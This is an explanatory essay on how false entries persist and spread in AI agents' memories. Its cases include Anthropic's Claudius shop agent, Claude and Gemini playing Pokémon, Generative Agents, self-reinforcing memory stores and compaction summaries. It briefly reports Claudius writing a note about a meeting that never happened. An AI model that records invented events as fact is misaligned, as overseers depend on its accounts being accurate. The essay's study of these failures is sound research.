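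After writing the false note, Claudius repeated the story to staff and then went back to running the shop normally. Anthropic doesn't know why it recovered, so the invented meeting may have helped or may just have coincided with the recovery. Either way, someone who judged notes by the behaviour that followed would have kept this one.

Correct conclusions could be short-lived too. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It is unknown whether Claudius wrote the plan down. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase.

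Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (December 2025) describes newer models and a different set-up. Claudius got a customer database for tracking orders and deliveries, a tool for setting reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, so it no longer had to write down the purchase price and remember to look it up. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic considers this rule one of the most effective changes. A shop agent that followed the same rule for deliveries would check the storeroom before restocking, regardless of what it had written in its notes about order 14.

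Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees had begun to tire of haggling, so nobody can say how much better records contributed. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claudius wrote false notes in either phase, or what happened to them. A second agent, added as chief executive, ran on the same model and shared many of Claudius's blind spots. The two sometimes chatted through the night, and after one such session Claudius listed "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" among its achievements.

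## Knowledge bases shown at every step in Pokémon-playing agents

Claudius and the Vending-Bench agents had to request their notes to read them. A developer can remove that step by having the software copy the whole knowledge base into every prompt. The agent then can't forget to look, and both corrections and false entries take effect at its next action. One Pokémon-playing agent took about 12,000 actions in 48 hours. At that pace, a false line left uncorrected for a day would appear in about 6,000 prompts.

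The store also has to stay small, because every line takes up part of the context window at every step. The agent therefore has to trim its notes and may delete true ones.

Most of the evidence on this design comes from agents playing Pokémon Red or Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, wins eight badges and then faces a final group of opponents. The game rarely demands quick reactions, but the player has to keep track of places and tasks for many hours. The agents played on public livestreams, and most of the accounts were written by viewers who watched for hundreds of hours but ran no experiments.

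### Claude Plays Pokémon

Hershey's stream began in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its first knowledge base had four sections, covering the agent's current status, progress, objectives and inventory. After each move, the software also returned a screenshot and some text read directly from the game's memory, such as the player's location, badges and items. Claude therefore saw its correct location alongside whatever it had written in its notes.

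When the history passed a set length, Claude wrote a summary, and the software replaced the old turns with it. A second model then checked the knowledge base for contradictions, gaps and outdated lines. It sent its comments to Claude, which decided what to change. Such a reviewer can notice when two notes disagree, but it has much less evidence of an error when the notes are all wrong in the same way.

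The instructions told Claude to rely on its notes rather than what it already knew about the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) describes the early runs. According to a comment under the post, Hershey's reason for the rule was that the model's own knowledge often did more harm than good. But the rule also means Claude is supposed to follow a false note even when it contradicts something Claude correctly remembers from a walkthrough.

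Some false notes did little damage. In Cerulean City, Claude recorded that it was standing at the entrance to the Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams, when it was actually outside an ordinary house. The knowledge base repeated the claim in its entries for position, landmarks and navigation progress, and the first step of the plan was to go in. The note therefore led directly to an action that could only fail. A few steps later Claude tried to enter, nothing happened, and it worked out its mistake.

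Bradshaw's second run ended much worse. Claude spent 78 hours in a cave called Mt. Moon, and later got stuck because it never spoke to Bill, a character the player must meet to progress. It walked in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken. The run stopped at 35,000 actions. A commenter describing what is probably the same run, though numbered differently, says that by then the knowledge base was almost entirely wrong about Claude's progress and where it should go next, and Claude kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. Only a reset removed these notes, and it deleted the true ones too.

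### The cave that Claude thought it had cleared

After that run, the stream got a new memory system of short-term and long-term text files, which Claude could edit and archive. Claude loaded the files it needed and put the others away. This system mixed two designs, since loaded files stayed in view but Claude had to choose to open the rest.

In the third run, after about 25 hours in and around Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle. When the whole team faints, the game sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center visited, which in this case was before the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it was now on the far side, so it recorded Mt. Moon as cleared and deleted its notes on the route through. Those notes were accurate and would have been the most useful ones once Claude discovered its mistake.

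The text from the game's memory didn't expose Claude's mistaken belief that it was past Mt. Moon, because Route 4 has the same name on both sides of the cave. Claude correctly read that it was on Route 4, which leads to Cerulean City, and looked for a path to the city that didn't exist on that side. Whenever it wandered back into the cave, it believed it had gone the wrong way. It then deliberately let its whole team faint to get out, at least eight times in a row, and wrote a strategy file recommending this. Each time, it woke up at the Pokémon Center, which it believed was past the cave, so the plan seemed to have worked.

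An agent that checks the world can still keep a false note if the check would give the same result whether the note was true or false. For example, a shop agent might look in the storeroom for order 14 and find last week's delivery of the same drinks.

By one viewer's account, the reviewing model at first supported the false claim that Claude had cleared Mt. Moon. Later it noticed that Claude was in a loop, and Claude decided to go through the cave. A reviewer can spot a loop without knowing the map, because the history shows the repetition. The accounts don't record whether Claude ever corrected the claim in its knowledge base, so the error may have remained there after the loop ended.

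Claude left the cave after 68 or 69 hours, about 43 hours after the lost battle. The false note may not explain those 43 hours. The second run took longer to get through the same cave, 78 hours, and nobody reports this false note in that run. The two runs are hard to compare, though, because the memory system had changed in between and two runs of the same model can differ widely by chance.

Measuring the false line's effect would require paired runs, with and without it, from a save made just after the lost battle. Emulators make saving easy, but each run might take days. The stream shows that a false entry can survive many rounds of the behaviour it causes. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because viewers write about spectacular failures and few would post about a bad note that Claude fixed in five minutes. Viewers' forecasts weren't reliable either. One commenter put the chance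 of Claude questioning its belief at "basically zero" shortly before it left the cave.

The same commenter noticed that Claude also disregarded true notes. It had written that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through an eastern wall, but it still tried the wall every time it came past. It also seemed drawn to the places its notes mentioned most. On one occasion it reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then immediately ran back to one it had seen hundreds of times. If this impression is right, even accurate notes that are always in view can mislead an exploring agent by repeatedly mentioning the same place.

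### Gemini Plays Pokémon and context poisoning

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the set-up. The agent keeps three main goals and several lesser ones, such as exploration and back-up plans. It writes a summary every 100 turns and compresses the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reads the same context, criticises the agent's play and tries to point out hallucinations.

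The agent also always sees a map, but the software writes it. When the player explores a square, the software reads its type from the game's memory and adds it to the map with a count of visits. The agent can misjudge what the map means for its route, but it can't record a wall where there is none. The agent writes its goals and summaries itself, so it can introduce errors into those.

Gemini's best-known false goal came from its training. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called Tea. The Tea doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue, but Gemini several times acted as if it needed it, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. Deleting the goal would probably not have helped for long, because the model could have produced it again from what it learned about the remake in training.

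*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for a worse form of the problem, in which false information about the game has entered many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. This can take a very long time to undo. The agent fixates on impossible or irrelevant goals and tries things that make no sense to a human viewer, such as walking in and out of a house to try to make a guard move. Gemini, too, repeatedly let its team faint on purpose instead of walking out of a place.

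Poisoning lasts because each copy of a false claim can restore the others. If the agent corrects a goal but the summary still contains the false claim, the agent may read it and write the goal again, and the next summary will draw on both. A small repair test by Xiao and colleagues was consistent with this: restoring the memory alone left part of the effect in place. When the agent sees its whole context at every step, someone repairing it has to find all the copies.

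*Gemini 2.5* attributes some of the fixations to the reviewer and the agent's goal-setting. This isn't surprising, since the reviewer read the same poisoned context as the agent it was judging. One commenter on Bradshaw's post suggested giving a summary of the recent steps to a model with an otherwise clean context, and expected it to recognise a loop. That would hide the old goals from the model, though a false summary could still mislead it.

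Gemini 2.5 Pro can read more than a million tokens, but once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

Gemini finished the game on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. A second run, which began on May 22, took 406.5 hours, exactly half as long, even though it included a difficult optional dungeon that the first had skipped. Several things had changed:

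- The second run used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Zhang had built and altered the software during the first run. For instance, he added a tool for boulder puzzles after Gemini had solved two of the four in a late cave. The second run had the finished software from the start.
- A new instruction told Gemini to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations.

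The new instruction appears to have prevented several hallucinations based on other Pokémon games, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few important places. It is not known how much of the saving came from fewer false goals. The report compares several Gemini models on the same software, and the choice of model had a strong effect. Zhang also removed all images from the context for part of the game, and the agent played about as well. The report describes no similar trial without the goals, the summaries or the reviewer, so the contribution of each is unknown.

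### Better notes, better eyesight or better tools

Claude still hadn't finished Pokémon Red by the end of 2025, when Opus 4.5 was playing. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that earlier Claude models wrote notes diligently but rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 read and used its notes, and if it had written down how to get somewhere, it could usually get there again. It also depended more on its notes, and a single wrong assumption in one could ruin its progress for days.

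Opus 4.5's step counts show both effects. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post from May 2026, the model searched systematically and kept good notes in the Safari Zone, a large area viewers had dreaded, and got through it in about 8,000 steps. It left behind an item it would need for the last cave, but later used its notes to go straight back to the right spot. In the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others, the model took 112,000 steps. It couldn't work out which switch did what and kept writing its mistakes into its notes. It eventually found the key it needed, though to viewers this looked more like luck than understanding.

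Claude also got past a mistaken belief by luck in an office tower called Silph Co. It was convinced that items lying on the ground were worthless, but the card key it needed was on the ground. It spent just over 50,000 steps on the tower before it picked up the key on one trip, for no apparent reason. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* doesn't say whether the belief was in Claude's notes. It credits the model's progress to persistence, since Claude kept going for weeks at obstacles where a person would have given up. That is a good reason not to treat a finished game as evidence of sound notes, because an agent that never stops trying may eventually do the right thing by accident while its notes still contain the mistake.

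Opus 4.5 had all eight badges by 230,000 steps but was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player pushes boulders onto switches. It couldn't see the switches. Its successor, Opus 4.6, started a new game and reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. Viewers disagree about how well Opus 4.6 could see. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* recalls that it could make out the switches but often dismissed them as items or decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

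Opus 4.7 beat the game in May 2026. The post attributes this mainly to its vision, since it could recognise the switches, and also says that it gave up failing approaches sooner. Note-keeping helped too, and one commenter describes Opus 4.7 using its own notes to solve the same boulder puzzles several times. But in one puzzle it had both a note and a screenshot showing a switch to the left, and still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Another post, *On getting unstuck*, attributes the progress to slow gains in memory, spatial reasoning and attention, plus some help from tools, rather than to a single cause.

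The tools had also changed. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots for later and send longer sequences of button presses in one turn, so its step counts aren't comparable with those of earlier models. Other help had been removed by then, including the reviewing model, the visual hints and much of the general advice. Opus 4.7 finished without anyone checking its notes, which shows that a strong enough model can manage without a reviewer, though it might have been faster with one. It was also lucky never to have a creature that knew Dig, a move earlier models had used to escape from caves when they were confused, which undid their work on the puzzles.

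Nobody has rerun the older models on the newest set-up, which would be the obvious way to separate these causes. Runs with other models suggest that tools can make a large difference. GPT-5.1 finished the longer Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, and *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* partly credits a map that fills in as the agent explores. But newer models evidently need less help than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, since Gemini has now beaten Pokémon Blue without the ready-made map and puzzle-solving helpers, although it could write its own programs to find paths. From these accounts, I think the notes played at most a supporting part, because they helped Claude repeat what it had already solved but had no information about what it had never seen.

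Saved screenshots are probably the most useful of the new tools for limiting false entries, even if they didn't determine the game's outcome. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past a building labelled "Poké" and mistook it for the shop because of its blue roof. When it later reached the real shop, labelled "Mart", it inferred from its screenshot of the first building that this was probably the Pokémon Center. A written note such as "shop, blue roof" would have preserved the mistake without the "Poké" label that helped Opus 4.7 notice it.

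At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic presented a Pokémon run that relied on vision alone, according to *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. Earlier versions had also given the model text from the game's memory. Without that text, an agent that misreads the screen has no independent record of its location to check a false note against.

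## Retrieval by similarity and reflective memory streams

Unlike an always-visible knowledge base, a vector store or memory stream can grow to thousands of entries, because software selects only a few for each prompt. A correction therefore helps only if it ranks high enough to be selected.

### Why a correction ranks beside the error

A vector store usually compares embeddings by their cosine similarity. For a query *q* and an entry *e*:

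cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

Suppose the shop agent asks whether order 14 has arrived. "Order 14 has arrived" and "order 14 has not arrived" both score high on similarity because both are about the arrival of order 14, and nothing in the question indicates which is true. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes similarity as a measure of "aboutness", whereas a factual memory needs correctness. Similarity scores are also continuous, while a fact is either right or wrong, so no cutoff in the ranked list separates true entries from false ones.

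*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) calls two entries "adversarial facts" when their cosine similarity is above 0.95 but their values differ. In its example, the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits one protein at a concentration of 2.3 nanomolar and another at 45.1 nanomolar. Both entries are true, but a search about the first protein may return the entry for the second. The paper proposes looking up entries by an exact key whenever a search matches many near-identical ones.

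Keyword search is no better than embedding search at telling a true record from an altered one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* tested three ranking methods on records that gave a figure for an invented company, either correctly or with one digit changed. The embedding model, MiniLM, scored a true record and its altered copy at most 0.0052 apart. A standard keyword method and a method that matches three-character sequences gave them identical scores, because the query contained the question and the changed digit was in the answer. Both methods broke these ties by returning the oldest records first, so a correction written late might not be retrieved.

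Corrections also don't always name what they correct. "The storeroom was empty at closing time" contradicts the note on order 14 without mentioning the order, so it may rank far below that note in a search. In a case that Deng and colleagues traced, a store held both an old count of 27 bird species and a later total of 32, but the search returned only the old count.

Retrieving more entries may not help much. In Mem0 stores of roughly 300 memories, *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) found 18 memories that were needed to answer questions but that Mem0 never returned. Their ranks ranged from 15 to 296, but their similarity scores ranged only from 0.45 to 0.60. A longer list or a lower threshold would therefore have let in many irrelevant memories along with the missing ones.

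Software that edits old entries often finds them by similarity search. In *StaleBench* (2026), a new entry used a short form of a name, and the search missed the old entry it was meant to replace, which used the full name. The software therefore never edited the old entry. Marking an entry as replaced, so that later searches can skip it, also depends on finding it first.

### Reading an entry makes it easier to find

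The memory stream in *Generative Agents* ranks entries by more than similarity:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each entry when the software stores it. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking somebody out on a date got an 8. The α's are weights, all set to 1. The highest-scoring entries that fit in the context window go into the prompt. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

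Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the entry. Each retrieval resets this count to zero, so an old entry that the software keeps retrieving can score higher on recency than a newer one it never retrieves.

Before adding the three parts, the software rescales each to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose that on the evening of day 30 the agent wrote both the false explanation, "the stocking helper is unreliable", and a correction, "the stocking helper works; the storeroom was empty". Over the next week it searched its memory for things that had gone wrong, and those searches returned the false explanation but not the correction. On day 37, just after another such search, the agent asked whether the helper worked.

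In the table, the least recently read entry in the store was last read 30 days ago, which gives it a recency of 0.03. Importance ratings cover the full scale from 1 to 10, and similarities range from 0.40 to 0.90. These ranges and the importance and relevance scores are invented, but the recency values are calculated from the formula.

| | False note | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieved | 0 | 168 |
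| Recency, before and after scaling | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.41 |
| Importance, before and after scaling | 4 → 0.33 | 6 → 0.56 |
| Relevance, before and after scaling | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.88 |
| Total | 2.17 | 1.85 |

The correction scores higher on importance and slightly higher on relevance, but it still ranks below the other note. To rank first, it would need an importance rating of 9, which is higher than the rating the model gave to asking somebody out. If recency were measured from when each note was written, the two would tie on recency and the correction would rank first.

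The gap matters only when there isn't room for both notes. If the software retrieves both, the time since last retrieval resets for both and the advantage disappears. The rule also helps true entries that the agent reads often, including a correction once it has reached the top of the ranking.

Rescaling can make small differences in recency matter a great deal. An entry just read has a recency of 1.00, and one unread for two days has a recency of 0.79. If no entry in the store has gone unread for longer, rescaling turns those values into 1 and 0.

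Some current products also rank entries by when they were last used. Mem0 offers an optional setting that multiplies an entry's relevance by up to 1.5 if the agent has just retrieved it, and by as little as 0.3 after weeks without use. Mem0 says this keeps outdated facts from competing with current ones, and that strong matches still rank highest. But a false entry in daily use gets the boost too. If it got the full boost and an unused correction got the full reduction, the two would tie even if the correction were five times as relevant, provided the false entry had passed the search's initial relevance filter.

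### How reflections multiply one false observation

The software adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150. In the simulated town, this happened two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 latest records and proposes three questions, such as what a character is passionate about. The software searches the stream with these questions, and the model draws five conclusions at a time from the results, citing the records that support each one. The software adds the conclusions to the same stream, where later searches and reflections can find them.

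If the model draws five conclusions for each of the three questions, one round can produce fifteen, and several of them can cite the same false record. The shop agent might read "order 14 has arrived" and the error message that followed, then conclude that the stocking helper is unreliable, that inventory reports lag behind deliveries, and that it should send every restocking request twice. The next round can build on those conclusions without returning to the original note. Plans are also stored in the stream, so the agent might later retrieve a plan to double its requests.

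Broad conclusions may also outrank the evidence against them. The model would probably rate "the helper is unreliable" as more important than "shelf 3 was empty", and it assigns that rating only once. *Generative Agents* describes no step that lowers the rating or rewrites a reflection when the supporting record turns out to be wrong. The software stores pointers from each conclusion to its evidence, so a developer could add such a step by tracing the pointers back from a false record to everything that cites it.

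Reflections do help characters give more believable answers. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a character with only raw observations chose the neighbour he met most often, though they only ever passed each other. With reflections, he chose a woman who shared his interest in research. In a test with 100 human judges, the full system scored 29.9 for believability, against 26.9 without reflections and 21.2 with no access to the stream. The judges could look through a character's memories, but they ranked the answers by believability, and a conclusion drawn from a false record can be very believable.

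### Memory errors in the simulated town

The town had 25 characters, all running on a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and the researchers interviewed them after two game days. Many of the errors they found were failures to retrieve memories. One character said he hadn't been following the local election, although he had heard that Sam was a candidate. Another, Tom, wasn't sure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he planned to discuss the election there with Isabella, the host. He had retrieved the plan to talk at the party but not the conversation in which he heard about the party.

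Characters rarely invented whole events, but they added details to true ones. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, though they had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. That detail came from the model's training, like the Tea that Gemini looked for in Pokémon Blue. When asked which other residents they knew, characters gave 453 answers, six of which (1.3%) were invented.

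Isabella's case shows how memory could change a character even when every record is accurate. Other characters kept suggesting ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The researchers attribute this partly to training that makes the model overly agreeable.

*Generative Agents* tracked how two facts spread through conversation. Over two days, the number of characters who knew about the party rose from one to thirteen, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight. The paper didn't track a false claim in the same way. But a character stores what it hears as an observation, so Isabella's invented announcement could have entered a listener's memory stream by the same route and then counted as evidence in the listener's next reflection.

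### A store that fills with the agent's own answers

New events kept arriving in the town, and some could contradict an error. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* studied an append-only store that received no new events, only the agent's own answers. The store began with ten records of a figure for an invented company, nine of them with the same wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure, and added the answer as a new record. The prompt included no warning that records might be wrong.

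Let *n* be the number of records in the store, *k* the number retrieved at each step (here 8), and *f* the false share of the whole store. If *j* of the retrieved records are false, the false share in view is φ = *j*/*k*. The copy function, γ(φ), is the probability that the agent then gives a false answer. Averaging it over the sets of records that a random draw might return gives γ̄(*f*), and the false share changes at each step by about

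(γ̄(*f*) − *f*) / *n*

So if 70% of the store is false and the agent answers falsely 80% of the time, the false share tends to rise.

In a nearly clean store with one false record among *n*, the false share stays level if one new record in *n* is false. If each draw retrieves eight records, the false record turns up in 8 of every *n* draws. The false share therefore holds steady if the agent copies the false record in one of every eight of those draws, and grows if the agent copies it more often. With *k* records per draw, the threshold is 1/*k*.

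Most runs ended with the share of false records near one of two extremes. Of 220 runs with five models, 39 finished with at most 31% of their records false, with an average of 16%, while 173 finished with mostly false records, with an average of 95%. The other eight ended in between. The mean across all runs was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within 10 percentage points of it. The highest possible share was 159 of 160 records, because the one true record from the start was still in the store.

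Two runs of one model, Gemma 3 27B, show how this happens. At the first step of both runs, seven of the eight records in view were false. In one run the model gave the true answer and went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps. In the other it gave a false answer and never gave the true one. Each answer becomes a record that later draws may return, and the models copied a falsehood more often when more of the records in view contained it. This feedback is why so few runs end in the middle. When the researchers replaced the model with a coin that came up "false" 30% of the time whatever the store contained, 113 of 300 runs ended there.

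The first few answers mattered most. In an earlier set of 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by step 2 predicted the outcome in 12, and the change by step 30 was no better a predictor. The researchers first attributed this to the store's small size at the start, but then showed that this explanation fails, and they have no other. Their formula for the average change doesn't explain it either. For four of the five models, it predicted that the false share would fall from the 90% starting point, yet 68% to 82% of those models' runs ended mostly false.

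Starting with fewer than nine false records helped only to a limited extent. With Gemma, 10 of 20 runs ended mostly false even when only one of the ten original records was wrong.

The effect also occurred in larger models. From the 90% starting point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o did in 14 of 20. The researchers had predicted that this would happen in fewer than half of the two models' combined runs. Neither model is current, and two models are too few to establish how the effect changes with capability.

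Models can rely only on the store for invented figures, so the researchers repeated the test with 36 real places and their capitals, planting another real capital as the error. Comparing the measured copy probability with 1/*k* correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. Prior knowledge made the models more resistant. When every record in view was false, they copied the error 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best, compared with 100% in the invented world. A shop agent's memory is closer to the invented world, because models don't learn facts such as whether order 14 has arrived during training.

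Because the store never deletes anything, it still contains true records even when most are false. With 90% of the records false, Gemma answered correctly 19% of the time from a single random draw, but 63% of the time it was right at least once in eight draws. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which of the eight was right.

### Checking early, and a filter that backfired

The researchers also replaced some of the agent's answers with verified true ones. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended mostly false, by how many verified answers they added and when. Without any verified answers, 47% of runs ended mostly false.

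| Verified answers in 150 steps | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Each cell covers 15 runs, so a single run changes a cell's result by about 7 points and the small gaps mean little. But early checks did best in every row, and a larger test with 220 runs per schedule confirmed the order. Running 45 checks at the end worked no better than running no checks.

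Dilution accounts for part of this. Adding fifteen true records to the original ten cuts the false share from 90% to 36% before the agent has written anything. Adding the same fifteen to a store of 145 reduces the false share by less than a tenth, and by then the agent has been reading and copying the error for most of the run. This suggests checking the storeroom when the shop agent first writes "order 14 has arrived", rather than waiting for an audit at the end of the month, when many more records would agree with the note.

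A consistency filter admitted new answers that agreed with most of the evidence, on the assumption that the majority is usually right. This was harmless or helpful when the store started mostly true. When the store started mostly false, the filter made matters worse by rejecting corrections and admitting more copies of the error, and every model ended with about 99% of its records false. Labelling records by source made no difference unless the label was related to whether a record was true.

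Reading its own store doesn't always lead an agent to create new errors on this scale. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), several agents shared a store, and their false claims came mainly from outside feeds. When the researchers stopped the agents of one commercial model family from reading the store, those agents proposed about three quarters fewer entries, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Reading the store had mostly led them to repeat claims that were already there. That repetition could still mislead a filter that counts a claim's supporters, though the study didn't test this.

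### Random draws and ranked results

All the runs behind the two extremes drew records at random, which a real vector store doesn't do. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* also tested ranking records by embedding similarity. When one record in ten was false at the start, this reduced the share of runs that ended with mostly false records from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, the share rose from 90% or slightly more to 100%.

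The ranking hardly changed, likely because the question never changed. In a check before the main test, the software returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, whereas random draws never repeated a set. New answers were added to the store but not shown to the agent, and the original records decided the outcome. The researchers suspected that the outcome depended on how much the number of false records shown to the agent varied from step to step. They tested this by fixing some of the eight places and filling the rest at random. As they fixed more places, fewer stores generally ended up mostly false, but the decline was not steady enough to meet the standard they had set in advance.

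A working shop agent probably falls between the two tests. It words its queries differently from day to day, so its results vary more than they would under a fixed ranking, but it still won't read a random sample of its memory. A memory stream differs from both because its recency score ranks the latest answers, and any the agent has just reread, higher. That could let a false answer reinforce itself much as it did under random draws, even in a store that began with almost no false answers. The experiment didn't include a recency score, so neither set of percentages applies directly to a memory stream.

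## Compaction and paged memory, which replace history with summaries

After compaction, the agent may have only a summary, so if the summary is wrong, the agent has nothing left to check it against. A vector store that never deletes anything still has the true records alongside the false ones.

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set length. The software that runs an agent usually waits until the context window is 90–95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. But models reason less well over long histories, so Anthropic advises starting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Slipstream*. The software then takes these steps:

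1. It sends the history to a summariser with instructions on what to keep. The summariser is usually the model that runs the agent.
2. It removes the old turns from the context window and inserts the summary. Some systems keep the original task and the latest turns word for word.
3. The agent carries on, and new turns build up after the summary.
4. When the history gets too long again, the summariser reads the first summary and the new turns, and writes a second summary from them.

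In symbols, the summary after compaction *t* is

*M*ₜ = C(*M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ)

where C is the summariser and *H*ₜ is the history since the last compaction. Anything older reaches the new summary only through the previous one, *M*ₜ₋₁. This is called a recursive summary.

Suppose the shop agent's context window fills on the evening of day 30. The history contains the supplier's email, the agent's own line "order 14 has arrived" and the error message from the failed restock. The summariser might write "order 14 arrived on day 30; the stocking helper reported an error". The email is then no longer in the window, and the next summariser will read only that sentence.

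Summaries also become shorter relative to the history as it grows. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, gave four open models histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens to summarize. The average summary grew only from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000, so its share of the history's length fell from 48% to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary barely changed the length.

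They also had each model summarise the same history ten times. The ten summaries differed in content, and they differed more when the history was 96,000 tokens long than when it was 4,000. Whether a summary keeps a particular detail therefore depends partly on chance, so a developer who inspects one good summary can't assume that another would keep the same details.

### Omitted, distorted and invented details

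A summary can omit a fact, distort it, or add something with no basis in the history. For order 14, it might leave out the expected date, change "expected on day 30" to "arrived on day 30", or add that the supplier had confirmed delivery by phone.

*Slipstream* gives real examples of all three. In one search task, the agent had partly verified a candidate called Tom and had two others still to check. The summary listed only the other two. Tom was the right answer, but the agent never returned to him. In a coding task, the agent was meant to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary extended the removal to every file, and the agent broke the program. In a third task, the agent had identified Tom Thumb as an 18-inch-tall performer, but the summary replaced him with a different person.

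Omissions accounted for roughly 90% of the failures examined in *Slipstream*. But omissions and distortions are not always distinct. For example, dropping the noon deadline from a supplier's delivery terms leaves a misleading rule.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents failed after different summary errors. In failed runs where a summary left out something critical, agents repeated finished work 18 points more often than in other failed runs. Summaries that presented a tentative idea as settled were more common in runs that stopped early (57%) than in runs that used up their allowed actions (46%). These are associations among failed runs, so they don't prove that the summary errors caused the behaviour.

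### A qualification through ten rewrites

Suppose each rewrite has a 0.9 chance of keeping the words "if ordered before noon". The chance that they survive ten rewrites is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

After the seventh rewrite, the words are more likely than not to be gone. To have a 90% chance of surviving all ten rewrites, they would need about a 99% chance of surviving each one. These figures assume that every rewrite carries the same risk and that nothing restores the words, though in practice a later email from the supplier could.

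Salle and colleagues measured losses over a real series of summaries. Their agents had to rebuild a piece of software from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no program derived from the original or wrapped around it. The rules appeared only in the first message, which the summary then replaced. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

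About 69% of the rules survived the first rewrite and 36% were left after the tenth, close to the worked example's 35%, but the losses came much earlier than in that example. If every rewrite had been as damaging as the first, only about 3% would have been left. Based on the published averages, each of the next nine rewrites kept about 93% of the remaining rules. This figure is rough because the later averages depend more on the models that compact most often. Still, it suggests that a developer who can check only one summary should check the first.

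The number of rules missing from the summaries depended heavily on the model, averaging 2.73 out of three for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The summariser had been explicitly told to include constraints that should persist.

### Where summary entries come from

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined what summaries add. Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, compacted the history into summaries with five headings. The 667 summaries contained 26,881 entries. A judge model called Jev estimated the probability that each entry contained information from the environment's outputs or the previous summary. They called an entry unsupported if that probability was below 0.5.

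| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Summarisers write so many plans partly because developers ask for them. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems, and 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. The summariser has to work out what remains to be done, and it writes its conclusions in the same form as the facts, so the agent can't tell the two apart after compaction.

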